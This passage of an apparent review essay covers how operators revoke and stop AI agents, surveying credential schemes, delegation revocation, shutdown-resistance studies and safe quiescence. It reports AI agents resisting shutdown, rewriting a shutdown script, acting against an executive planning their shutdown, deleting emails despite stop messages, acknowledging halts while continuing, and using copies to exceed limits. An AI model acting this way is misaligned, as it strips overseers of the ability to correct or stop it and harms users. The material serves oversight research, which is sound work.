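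A lower maximum age also makes missing heartbeats more likely to interrupt legitimate agents. With Deochake's recommended settings, a maximum age of 30 seconds and an interval of 10 seconds, a legitimate group of agents freezes after about 40 seconds without heartbeats. In a simulation where one heartbeat in ten went missing, services refused 0.15 per cent of legitimate requests at a maximum age of 30 seconds, and 1.11 per cent at 10 seconds. An operator can hand out heartbeats in advance to cover a planned outage, but stopping the parent then has no effect until those heartbeats run out, unless the operator can reach the services and replace the parent's key.

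Deochake tested a prototype with five agents that called tools continuously. After the operator killed their parent, agents that needed heartbeats made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. Agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds before counting ended. Both groups made about four calls a second, and at that rate the agents with ordinary tokens would have made about 14,000 calls before their tokens expired.

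In a group of 49 agents on four levels, stopping the top agent cut off all the others within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit. A smaller test with three levels took 8.16 seconds against a limit of 8. Deochake counts this as a pass, and timing error may explain the extra 0.16 seconds, but no test should exceed a strict limit.

The headline claim of a window 90 times shorter than with OAuth comes from comparing 40 seconds with a one-hour token that no service checks again before it expires. The window is 7.5 times shorter than with five-minute certificates. While the network works, a central check at every action would give a shorter window than either the heartbeat or the certificates. The heartbeat's main advantage is that its limit also holds when the network fails. All the measurements come from a workstation and a sandbox, and Deochake has not tested the system across real data centres.

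The proof also depends on the parent's signing key staying secret. A thief with that key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, and stopping the thief requires a message to every service. A thief with only a sub-agent's key, as in the Vercel case, would lose access once the copied heartbeats expired, unless the thief could collect new ones. Like any revocation window, this one excludes the time needed to notice the problem.

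### Counting operations instead of seconds

Limiting a permission to a number of seconds lets a fast agent do far more than a slow one. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) proposes limiting the number of operations instead, an idea the OpenID Foundation's paper had also raised. He is an engineer at Okta, which sells identity software, and he takes the argument from computer processor design.

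In a processor with several cores, each core keeps copies of the data it is using in its own small, fast memory, called a cache. When one core changes a value, the copies in other caches become out of date. Revoking a permission creates a similar problem, because an agent's token is like a cached copy of a decision that has since changed. A common method of keeping caches consistent, known as cache coherence, labels each copy as modified, exclusive, shared or invalid. In Parakhin's version for permissions, "modified" means that an agent may delegate the permission, "exclusive" that it is the only holder, "shared" that other agents also hold it, and "invalid" that the agent has lost it.

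The comparison is useful because chip designers have studied how to limit the use of outdated copies. They can invalidate every copy at once, let copies expire, or make each core fetch fresh data at set points. Parakhin applies the last method by giving an agent a credential for *n* operations. If the agent has used *k* of them when someone revokes the permission, it can perform at most *n* − *k* more, however fast it works, before it has to ask for a new credential, which the authority refuses.

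Parakhin checked the correspondence by going through the state changes one by one and did not produce a computer-checked proof. The analogy is also limited because processor caches are linked by reliable wiring, whereas an agent may be out of contact for hours.

He then compared four methods in a simulation that divides time into steps called ticks. He ran each method ten times in each of three invented scenarios, for 120 runs in all. In the bank scenario, ten agents each had a 50% chance of acting in each tick. In the sales scenario, one agent performed 100 operations every tick. In the anomaly scenario, an automatic monitor revoked permission after a burst of 12 operations a tick. The table gives the average number of unauthorised operations.

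| Method | Bank | Sales | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell every agent at once | 14.9 | 500 | 108 |
| Credential with a time limit | 29.9 | 6,000 | 2,950.8 |
| Check at intervals | 35.3 | 2,400 | 10.8 |
| Credential with an operation limit | 32.3 | 50 | 16.0 |

The sales figures follow almost entirely from the settings. At 100 operations a tick, an agent with a credential that lasts 60 ticks performs 6,000 operations, and an agent with one limited to 50 operations performs 50. A time limit of half a tick would also have allowed 50. Parakhin reports that every result matched his formulas exactly, but his formula for checks at intervals gives 2,800 with the scenario's network delay of five ticks. He gets 2,400 by using a delay of one tick.

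In the anomaly scenario, the time-limited credentials lasted 3,000 ticks but the simulation ran for only 300, so the credentials could never expire during it. Operation limits gave no advantage in the bank scenario, where the agents were slow and the time-limited credentials happened to have only 20 ticks left.

The short proof is sound and supports an operation limit better than the simulation does, but it leaves some practical problems. In the simulation each agent counts its own operations, and a compromised agent can't be trusted to do that. If the services count instead, an agent limited to 50 operations might get 400 by using eight gateways that don't share their totals. Sharing the totals adds network traffic, and so does frequent renewal. Parakhin estimates that one operation in 50 needs an extra exchange when the limit is 50, and one in ten when the limit is ten.

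An operation limit alone also suits slow agents badly. One that acts once a day could keep a 50-operation credential for seven weeks after its revocation. Using both limits avoids this:

unauthorised operations ≤ the smaller of (operation limit) and (rate × window)

With a limit of 50 operations and the earlier 72-second window, an agent making 100 calls a second could make 50 unauthorised calls, while one making a call a minute could make one or two. Parakhin acknowledges that a hostile agent could use its remaining operations for whatever does the most damage, so a credential for payments needs a much lower limit than one for reading files.

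### Withdrawing a single link

When an agent loses a permission, any agents it passed that permission to usually have to lose it too. The simplest rule is to revoke the permission from every agent further down the delegation chain. That works if each agent gets its permission from only one source, but a specialist agent often serves several others.

Suppose a company's scheduling agent, A, and billing agent, B, have both allowed a document agent, C, to read customer files. C has in turn allowed D, a translation agent run by another company, to read them. If the company withdraws the permission A gave C, C and D can both still read the files on B's authority. Cutting off every agent that received access through A would stop them both, but it would also interrupt B's work.

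Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, set out a rule for withdrawing one link without this damage. They draw the delegations as a graph and find every agent that can be reached from the original source of authority, before and after removing the link:

agents that lose permission = agents reachable before − agents reachable after

| Link withdrawn | Route still open to C | Who should lose permission | Who loses it if everything below goes |
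|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | Through B | Nobody | C and D |
| B to C | Through A | Nobody | C and D |
| Both A to C and B to C | None | C and D | C and D |
| C to D | Both | D | D |

If software checked the two withdrawals in the third row separately, each against the original graph, it would find that neither disconnects anyone and would leave C and D with access that nobody authorises. Liu and colleagues found that, in random graphs, combining separate results this way missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of cases. A company is most likely to withdraw several links together during an emergency, when such a mistake would be most serious.

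An organisation can also withdraw too few permissions. If B had never given C permission, withdrawing A's grant should stop both C and D. An organisation that can see only its own agents would stop C but miss D, which belongs to someone else.

Under VERA, the organisation behind each grant signs it, and the recipient's organisation signs a list of all the grants its agent has accepted. This prevents anyone from hiding B's grant to make C look unauthorised. A revocation names the grant being withdrawn, and a service can work out from the signed records which agents have lost permission without consulting a central server. Each graph of grants covers one permission, so if A had let C read calendars and B had let it read invoices, withdrawing A's grant would end C's access to calendars.

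Liu and colleagues tested a prototype on 500 recorded runs of workflows they built with LangGraph, a framework for agent software. In all 320 withdrawals where an agent had another source of permission, VERA preserved the agent's access, while revoking everything below the withdrawn permission removed it. Each workflow ran 20 times, so far fewer than 320 of these cases were distinct. They also examined the public code of 28 LangGraph applications and found agents with more than one parent in 31 of 47 graphs. This suggests the problem is common, although a connection in the code isn't always a grant of permission.

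VERA assumes that any one source of permission is enough. If company policy required both A and B to approve C's access, withdrawing either approval should stop C, so the software would need a different rule. VERA determines who should lose permission, but it doesn't cover how the revocation reaches the gateways.

How much to revoke also depends on the reason for the withdrawal. If the company withdrew A's grant because C was leaking files, it should revoke C completely rather than keep it running for B. Sometimes only some of the work is suspect. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) covers the case where an attacker takes over an agent after it has delegated tasks, while the agents below it still have valid credentials. Its model restricts requests that come through the compromised agent and leaves unrelated branches alone. It refuses a request if the necessary security information is missing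 or out of date. The paper supports the model with worked examples but has no measurements.

### Agents that copy or replace themselves

Some agents can change their own code, launch copies of themselves, or restore an earlier version. A system that checks each new version separately may approve every one and still fail to limit what they do in total. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units of money and produces two successors. Each successor passes the checks and inherits the full allowance, so together they can spend 200. Copying gets around a limit on operations in the same way, since ten copies allowed 50 operations each can perform 500.

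One proposed solution is a central ledger, outside the agents' control, that divides an agent's authority among its successors without duplicating it. If the original agent has spent 30 of its 100 units, two successors might receive 40 and 30. The ledger retires the original and activates the successors in a single step, so a crash can't leave both generations active. If someone later restores the original code from a backup, the ledger treats it as a new generation, and the 30 units remain spent.

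Each generation of an agent has an identity that includes a record of all its ancestors. To withdraw authority from a whole family, an operator adds the common ancestor to a revocation list. Every descendant then fails the next time it attempts a protected action, even if it was offline at the time of the revocation. The operator does not have to find all the copies first. A descendant can resume protected actions only with a new grant from an independent source.

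Zhu and Wang's guarantees are strong, but their proofs assume that every protected action passes through software that checks the ledger. Their prototype gave the expected answer in all 32 test cases and passed 16 crash simulations, but it does not verify who is making a request. The ledger also cannot restrain an agent that copies itself to an outside machine along with an ordinary token, because any service that accepts the token without checking the ledger will treat the copy as the original.

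## Whether an AI agent obeys an instruction to stop

Cancelling a credential works whether or not the agent cooperates, but most people who want an agent to stop tell it to. Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, tried this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had told it to look through her inbox and propose emails to archive or delete, but to wait for her approval before doing anything. The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to free up the agent's working memory. Yue said the instruction to wait was lost in the process.

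The agent began deleting emails, and at 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it kept issuing commands. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed every process on it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The agent later admitted violating her instruction and promised not to do it again, but another compaction could remove that promise, as one had removed the instruction.

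Yue's restriction had lapsed, but the agent still had access to the mailbox. If she had given it read-only permission, it couldn't have deleted anything even after losing the instruction. The ignored messages are harder to explain. The agent may not have received them until it finished a batch of commands, or it may have received them and carried on. The screenshot she posted doesn't show which.

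A stop request is more text in the model's input, and the task may outweigh it. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a model only produces output, which a separate program turns into actions. Whoever controls that program can stop the actions regardless of what the model writes. Yue stopped the agent by killing the program after messages to the model failed.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether models stop when a halt notice arrives partway through a task. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, had to check the health of a server, and the notice arrived after their first or second command. They acknowledged it in all 20 runs where it came as a message in the conversation, but never mentioned it in the 20 runs where it appeared in the output of a command. They did not stop in any of the 40 runs, and ran about two and a half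 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of runs on the same test.

Munirathinam then added a program that watched for the notice and ended the run itself. As expected from its design, it stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23 per cent when stopping was left to the models. The acknowledgements are worrying because an operator who saw one would probably have assumed that the agent had stopped. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating safety tests, counts it as a failure when an agent acknowledges a pause but keeps using its tools.

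### Why an agent might avoid a shutdown

An agent rewarded for finishing a task gets no reward if someone switches it off first. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose finishing earns a reward of 1 and there is a 10 per cent chance of a shutdown before then. The agent can expect 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables it, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if it has no fear of death.

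In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried adjusting an agent's reward so that it would accept a shutdown, but at best this made it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead gives the agent a positive incentive to leave the switch alone. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

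A rational human allows good actions and blocks bad ones, so waiting gives the robot the benefit of the good ones without the harm of the bad. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way:

gain from waiting = the smaller of (chance the action is good × average benefit) and (chance it is bad × average harm)

If a robot estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm, acting at once is worth 2 units on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a human who will stop the action only if it is harmful is worth 6 on average, 4 more than acting at once.

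The result depends on the human choosing well. Suppose, more crudely than the paper does, that the human chooses wrongly a fixed share of the time. The robot in the example should still wait as long as the human is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. If it is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, it should wait only if the human is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. When the stakes are equal, a robot that would otherwise act should defer only to someone who errs less often than it expects to. An overconfident robot will therefore defer too little. Deference is sometimes a mistake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

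The game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that even a robot helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Letting the two exchange limited information can make the robot defer less. An agent that has read ten thousand documents its operator hasn't seen has a similar information advantage.

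Other researchers have tried to change the agent's goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to rewrite a goal so that the agent accepts updates and shutdown. In a simple simulated world, agents with the rewritten goal usually accepted a shutdown, while agents trained by standard methods almost never did. Perez also reports a proof by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary scale of rewards can make it always wrong to evade a shutdown, because the penalty would have to be infinitely large. Benavoli and colleagues would instead rank the stop command above every other objective. The simplest way to attempt this with a language model is to write the ranking into its instructions.

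### Whether clearer instructions are enough

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Across 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs, according to Perez. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter instructions mostly reduced the rate, but that for one model, Grok 4, it rose from 93 to 97 per cent. Most models also resisted more when the instruction to allow a shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that are supposed to outrank the user's. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication with OpenAI's o4-mini, found that the model resisted in about 15 per cent of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

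In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a very different result in a similar test by changing the wording. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version and counted anything but immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only tried to save its work first.

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
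| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after handing in its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. Palisade's own clarified wording worked less well than the team's when the team tried it. Obedience that depends on exact phrasing is fragile, and the team doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere. Even in this test, no failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 ignored stop orders in every million.

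The team concluded that the models were confused about priorities and that the test gave little evidence of a wish to survive. Gemini's written reasoning supports this, because it included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle in 89 per cent of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite a warning. Palisade also thinks the models were mainly trying to finish the task, so the two groups disagree more about how far clearer wording removes the problem than about the motive.

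In one of two objections to the DeepMind post, a reader compared the test to a maths quiz at which you have been told to let go of your pen if someone comes to take it. The reader argued that few people would find that confusing enough to hide the pen. A member of the team replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because a voice announcing that the game will end if you pick up the key sounds like part of the game.

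The other objection was that the motive hardly matters, because a model that concludes in each new task that a shutdown would get in the way will resist as reliably as one with a lasting wish to survive. The team answered that people can control a goal they have supplied by adding a rule that overrides it. I think this is right when someone has foreseen the conflict and written the rule, as the team had. It is less reassuring for a long task in which the agent meets conflicts nobody foresaw.

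An unfinished task doesn't explain every case in which a model resists being shut down. In an Anthropic study that Perez describes, leading models were placed in a simulated company, and in 79 to 96 per cent of runs they acted against the executive who planned to shut them down. Most still did so when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have had the same priorities, though the scenarios were contrived. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) covers research in which models used deception to keep other models from being shut down, which self-preservation wouldn't explain.

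The newest result comes from an audit of DeepSeek V4 Pro that DeepSeek commissioned and Concordia AI, a Beijing company, published on 25 November 2026. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model resisted shutdown in 40 per cent of the relevant runs, and in 12 per cent with DeepSeek's guardrails on. This is puzzling because the shutdown was due only after the task was done, the condition under which DeepMind's three models had always complied. But 80 per cent of the runs without guardrails showed signs that the model knew it was in a test, and the public summary omits the prompts and the number of cases.

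A little evidence comes from ordinary use rather than tests. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) reports a case that OpenAI disclosed in October. An internal model working as a researcher's assistant read in a chat that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea, saved notes for a handover and warned the researcher. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not count this as misalignment, but said that preparing for shutdowns could make other incidents more serious. Most of what the model did was useful, and a conscientious employee would also have left notes.

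### Stop orders an agent can check

An agent may have good reason to ignore a stop order, because outsiders can plant instructions in the files and web pages it reads. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator's privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models recordings of agents working on programming tasks, inserted a stop request partway through, and let the models check whether the request carried a trusted operator's digital signature. In 63,000 trials, the models failed to stop in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. An earlier round used the same requests but gave the models no way to check them. In a further test, also without a check, the researchers planted stop requests from no trusted source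 in files and query results that the agent would read. The table covers one of the three sets of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
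| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check whether a request to stop was genuine, the models mostly either obeyed planted requests or ignored genuine ones. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request but usually obeyed a planted one, while Qwen never obeyed a planted request but ignored almost half the genuine ones. With a check, Fable 5 stopped for every genuine request. Part of the improvement may come from the instructions that accompanied the check, which made it clearer whom to obey by naming a trusted operator.

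Some agents confirmed that a request to stop was genuine but carried on anyway. In sessions recorded from real developers' work, 61 per cent of the failures came after the agent had confirmed the request. The usual explanations were that the task came first or was nearly finished. When one request said that the agent had used 95 per cent of its budget and must stop immediately, Kimi hurried to apply its fix before the budget ran out.

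Resistance also depended on the wording of the instruction. In the developers' sessions, "Stop now, please" met the most resistance, at 2.7 per cent. A message that the requesting team had cancelled the task met the least in all three sets, at 0.3 per cent in the developers' sessions. This fits the view that models resist in order to finish the task, since a cancellation leaves nothing to finish. An operator may therefore meet less resistance by cancelling the task than by ordering a halt.

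The trials recorded only how a model responded to one request, and the researchers blocked any commands it then tried to run. An agent that talked its operator out of sending the request would have scored as fully obedient. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to stop in fewer than one in ten cases in these trials, compared with four in ten in Concordia's test without guardrails, so a model's failure rate in one test is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

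### Agents that accept a correction and plan around it

Operators often want an agent to change course rather than stop. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested how agents carrying out tasks on websites respond when the user adds to the request, revises it or withdraws part of it partway through. All six models had trouble, and even capable ones often kept relying on assumptions that the user had just made obsolete.

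In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) argues that this kind of failure would be especially dangerous in military agents. An agent might misread an order because an enemy has planted false information, or trust its own evidence over its commander's. It might take many small steps, each permitted, that together can't be undone. Over a long mission, the commander's picture of what the agent is doing may become so outdated that corrections no longer make sense. In a group, one agent's odd behaviour could make the others defensive and harder to correct, which would make them look odd too.

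The remaining failure, which Sahoo calls correction absorption, occurs when an agent formally accepts a correction but fits it into its existing plan so that little changes. In Sahoo's invented example, eight drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. The commander tells them all to disregard it. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the target.

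To detect this, Sahoo would measure what the agent does and ignore what it reports:

correction impact ratio = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change

The drone scores 0.4. Sahoo would require at least 0.6 for moderate corrections and 0.9 for large ones, such as aborting a mission. Commanders would also occasionally test whether the agent still responded by sending small, harmless corrections that it couldn't tell from ordinary orders.

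The ratio is a good idea, but it can hide the failure it is meant to catch. Of the three drones that had believed the false data, two complied fully and one did not, yet the average for the three is 0.8, a comfortable pass. A standard of 0.9 is also strange for an order to abort, because a group of ten attack drones would meet it if nine turned back and the tenth struck. A commander would need a score for each drone, and an abort requires every score to be 1. Small test corrections can also miss a failure, because an agent that readily adjusts its route may still resist giving up its target.

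Sahoo reports no experiments, so it is unknown how often military agents would absorb corrections. People can also behave this way, and the exception in the Iranian president's March 2026 order made it possible for officers to do so.

### Human and machine obedience

Perez writes that the law on stopping dangerous machinery has always assumed that only people, not the machines themselves, might resist. Volkswagen's engineers and managers arranged for its cars to cheat on emissions tests, so prosecutors could charge them. But an AI agent may work against a stop order without anyone having intended it to.

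Officers who defy a stop order also risk their careers and their freedom. The Navy relieved the captain of the *Stark* of command, and every other captain in the Gulf could learn from that. An agent has no career to lose. Its developer can retrain it, which may change how later versions behave, but that is closer to teaching than to deterrence. Yue's agent apologised to her but faced no penalty for its mistake.

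A major advantage of retraining over punishment is that a correction can reach every copy of a model. Developers can also test a model thousands of times before relying on it, which would be impossible with an officer. But copies also share faults. Suppose each of 1,000 officers has an independent 1 per cent chance of ignoring a stop order. About ten will ignore it, and the other 990 may be able to contain them. If 1,000 copies of a model share a flaw that a particular order has a 1 per cent chance of triggering, the expected number that ignore the order is still ten, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 will ignore it. Real agents fall between these two cases, because their situations differ and the same model can respond differently to the same message.

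Building agents to always obey also removes a safeguard that has worked before, the judgement of the people in the chain of command. Soviet command centres relied on their own judgement when they disregarded a false alert in the 1970s, as Vasily Arkhipov did by most accounts on the submarine B-59. Soldiers are expected to refuse a plainly illegal order, such as one to shoot prisoners, and a government planning a massacre has to find people who will carry it out. Agents that obeyed every properly signed order would make a massacre easier to organise, and they would also obey a thief who had stolen the signing key.

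Most of this concerns orders to act. An order to stop is rarely a crime, so designers could build an agent that halts on any verified stop order but can still refuse orders to attack. Such an agent would sometimes halt when it shouldn't, which is serious for a missile battery under fire but trivial for an agent sorting email.

Sahoo's rules for military agents don't make this distinction. An agent would have to defer whenever its operator explicitly overrides its assessment, whatever its own evidence, unless deferring would break a built-in safety constraint. Sahoo recognises that the operator may be mistaken or compromised and relies on higher-level monitoring to detect this. On the *Vincennes*, an agent that had read the airliner's altitude correctly would have had to report the disagreement and then accept the captain's judgement, unless it had a built-in rule against firing at a climbing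 aircraft.

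## Stopping an agent without causing new harm

An agent that immediately obeys every genuine order to stop can still cause harm by stopping. Many tasks have intermediate stages that are worse than either not starting or finishing, such as when a buyer has paid for something but not yet received it. If an operator revokes the agent's credentials at such a stage, the agent can no longer make things worse, but it also can't repair what it started. The operator may not know which stage the task has reached, because the agent chooses its own steps.

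### What a stopped agent leaves behind

The most obvious risk is that the agent's work is left half done. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that rents a flat for its user. The assistant pays a holding deposit, which the user loses if the application fails. The letting agency's own agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly detects that this exceeds what the user allowed and ends the task, which keeps the user's data private but loses the deposit. A person in the same position could have negotiated, or decided that keeping the deposit was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman want the system to offer the user that choice before it aborts.

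Queued actions can also take effect after an agent is stopped. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists a since-fixed flaw in OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. The flaw let an approved action wait in a queue and still run after someone had tightened the policy that allowed it.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. Each had a setup in which a tool's action took effect after the software had confirmed that the run was cancelled. This depended on details that an operator would rarely see, such as whether the tool ran on a separate thread. In three of the frameworks, an action could also take effect after the software had reported a timeout. A fourth delayed that report until the action had finished, and a fifth did not allow time limits on tools it couldn't interrupt.

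The protocols that connect agents offer little guarantee that a request to stop will work. *Airlock* (2026) compares what "stop" means in several of them. Under the Model Context Protocol, which links agents to tools, the recipient of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Under A2A, which agents use to delegate to one another, an operator cannot cancel everything at once and must list the tasks and cancel each one, with no guarantee of success.

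Stopping an agent can cause harm if its job is to protect something. Suppose a company uses an agent to block attackers on its network, and each block lasts an hour unless the agent renews it. The company revokes the agent's authority at 2 a.m. because it has also been blocking customers. By 3 a.m., every attacker it had blocked can try again. The Patriot batteries that lost their authority to fire in 2003 left a similar gap in protection.

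Other systems may depend on the agent without anyone remembering that they do. If an agent that updates a pharmacy's stock count every hour is revoked when the count is 40 boxes, the count stays at 40. The program that orders supplies therefore doesn't order more, and the pharmacy runs out without any error message. A time stamp on the count would let the ordering program reject an old figure. Undoing an agent's work can also disrupt other systems. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents have worked on the same data, reversing one agent's changes may require coordination with the others.

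### Outsiders who have not heard

People outside the organisation may keep relying on an agent's authority after it has ended. Suppose a company revokes a purchasing agent's authority on Monday by cancelling its access to company accounts. The agent runs on another firm's computers and can still send email. On Tuesday it orders £20,000 of paper from a supplier it has used for a year, and the supplier delivers.

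At common law the company may have to pay, because the agent may still have apparent authority, which rests on what the principal (here the company) has led the outsider to believe. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) states that when an agent discloses whom it represents and has actual or apparent authority, the contract is between that principal and the outsider. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that nobody could safely deal with an agent if principals could keep the gains from their agents' deals and disown the losses. The law therefore makes the principal responsible for managing how the agent's authority appears to outsiders.

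A supplier who deals with a human agent has further protection, because the agent implicitly warrants that they have authority and can be liable if they don't. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the supplier has more reason to pursue the company. Blaming the software is unlikely to help the company. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a Canadian tribunal's 2024 decision against Air Canada, which had argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The paper also argues that a responsible director could not deploy an agent without a means of revoking its authority, because agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents.

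The company can end the agent's apparent authority with known suppliers by writing to them, but an agent that finds its own suppliers may have dealt with firms nobody at the company has heard of. The company therefore needs a list of the agent's contacts, stored where it will survive the agent's shutdown.

### Proving that nothing is still running

Inside the organisation's own systems, the operator needs to know when the old authority has stopped producing effects. Zhu and Wang, in their work on long-running agents, precisely define this condition, quiescence, for a single grant of authority. Every service that can carry out a protected action must be refusing new actions under that grant, and someone must have accounted for every relevant action a service accepted before it began refusing. Work that depends on the grant must have ended or moved to another valid grant.

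Their procedure has six steps.

1. A central ledger retires the grant, so that nobody can issue or extend authority under it. The ledger also fixes the list of services to check and of messages already sent between them.
2. The software finds all the work that relies on the retired grant. If a task also has an independent grant from someone else, it may continue, but only after an explicit switch that produces a receipt.
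3. Each service puts up a fence, a point in its own log after which it refuses any action under the retired grant. It issues a receipt for each relevant action it accepted before the fence.
4. The software matches every message sent between services with a record that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
5. Each service signs a report that covers its fence, its receipts and anything still open or unknown.
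6. A separate verifier combines the reports. It returns "quiescent" and issues a certificate only if everything balances, "not quiescent" if it finds live work, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing.

The fourth step covers jobs in transit between services, which separate checks would miss. If one check looks at a service's outbox just before it sends a message, and another looks at the receiving service's inbox just before that message arrives, both can correctly find nothing while a job is still on its way.

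Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases on a prototype. In some of them, a worker had already scheduled an action when the controller tried to stop it. In the two cases that relied on cancelling the task, the cancellation was acknowledged but the action still took effect. The action also went through when the controller retired the grant without a fence. When it used both, the service refused the action, even after a restart and when another process was using outdated information. All 17 cases ended as expected. A separately written checker produced the same result in every case and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide an error.

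All of this ran on local software with harmless test actions, so it shows that the logic works but is little evidence about real providers. The proof also assumes that the list of services is complete and that each service can enforce a fence and report accurately. Many outside services offer neither a fence nor a reliable way to check what is still pending, and for those the verdict stays "indeterminate". Zhu and Wang prove that a better observer could not fix this, because two remote systems can look identical from outside even when only one still holds a late action.

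A certificate doesn't mean that the task is complete or that anyone has reversed earlier actions. The assistant that paid the holding deposit could be quiescent even if the deposit was never refunded.

### Checking authority at the last moment

A fence works because the service checks authority when it accepts an action. Santos-Grueiro generalizes this idea into a rule for agents, which often read an approval, spend time preparing, and act later. The service should check authority at the commit point, the last moment it can still withhold the effect, and it should perform the check and the change in one indivisible step. Otherwise, authority can be revoked after the check but before the change.

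The check passes only if the approval is still live, the facts it depended on still hold, any earlier work it required is finished, the request exactly matches what someone approved, and nobody has cancelled the route by which the agent is acting. All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a document. The document is then updated to version 8, and the manager approves a change to that version but later revokes this second approval. A check that tested each condition separately could let the change through because the first approval is live and the second is for the current version, even though no live approval covers version 8.

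Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published security flaws in three agent products. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, an approval stayed in effect after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting a script that another person had approved.

In a further study, five models carried out tasks during which an approval or another necessary condition changed. Their instructions allowed them to act only while the approval and the condition both held. With no signal of the change, every model acted without authority in most runs. A timely notice reduced this from 30 of 36 runs to none for Claude Sonnet 5.5, from 25 to one for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 34 to ten for Gemma 4. Giving the models a tool to look up the current status helped much less, because most seldom used it after the change. GPT used it in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet used it in 12 and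 still made 22 unauthorised changes. Operators should notify an agent of a revocation as well as enforce it, since an agent that has been told can stop at a sensible point.

The check itself is cheap, adding less than a millisecond on average in Santos-Grueiro's tests. It is harder when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. The approval service then issues a reservation, a single-use permission for one exact action, which the other service uses up as it makes the change. A reservation can outlive the revocation:

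latest use after issue ≤ lifetime of the reservation + 2 × clock error

If a reservation lasts 30 seconds and clocks are accurate to within one second, an agent could still act up to 32 seconds after the approval service issued the reservation, even if someone revoked the approval in the first second.

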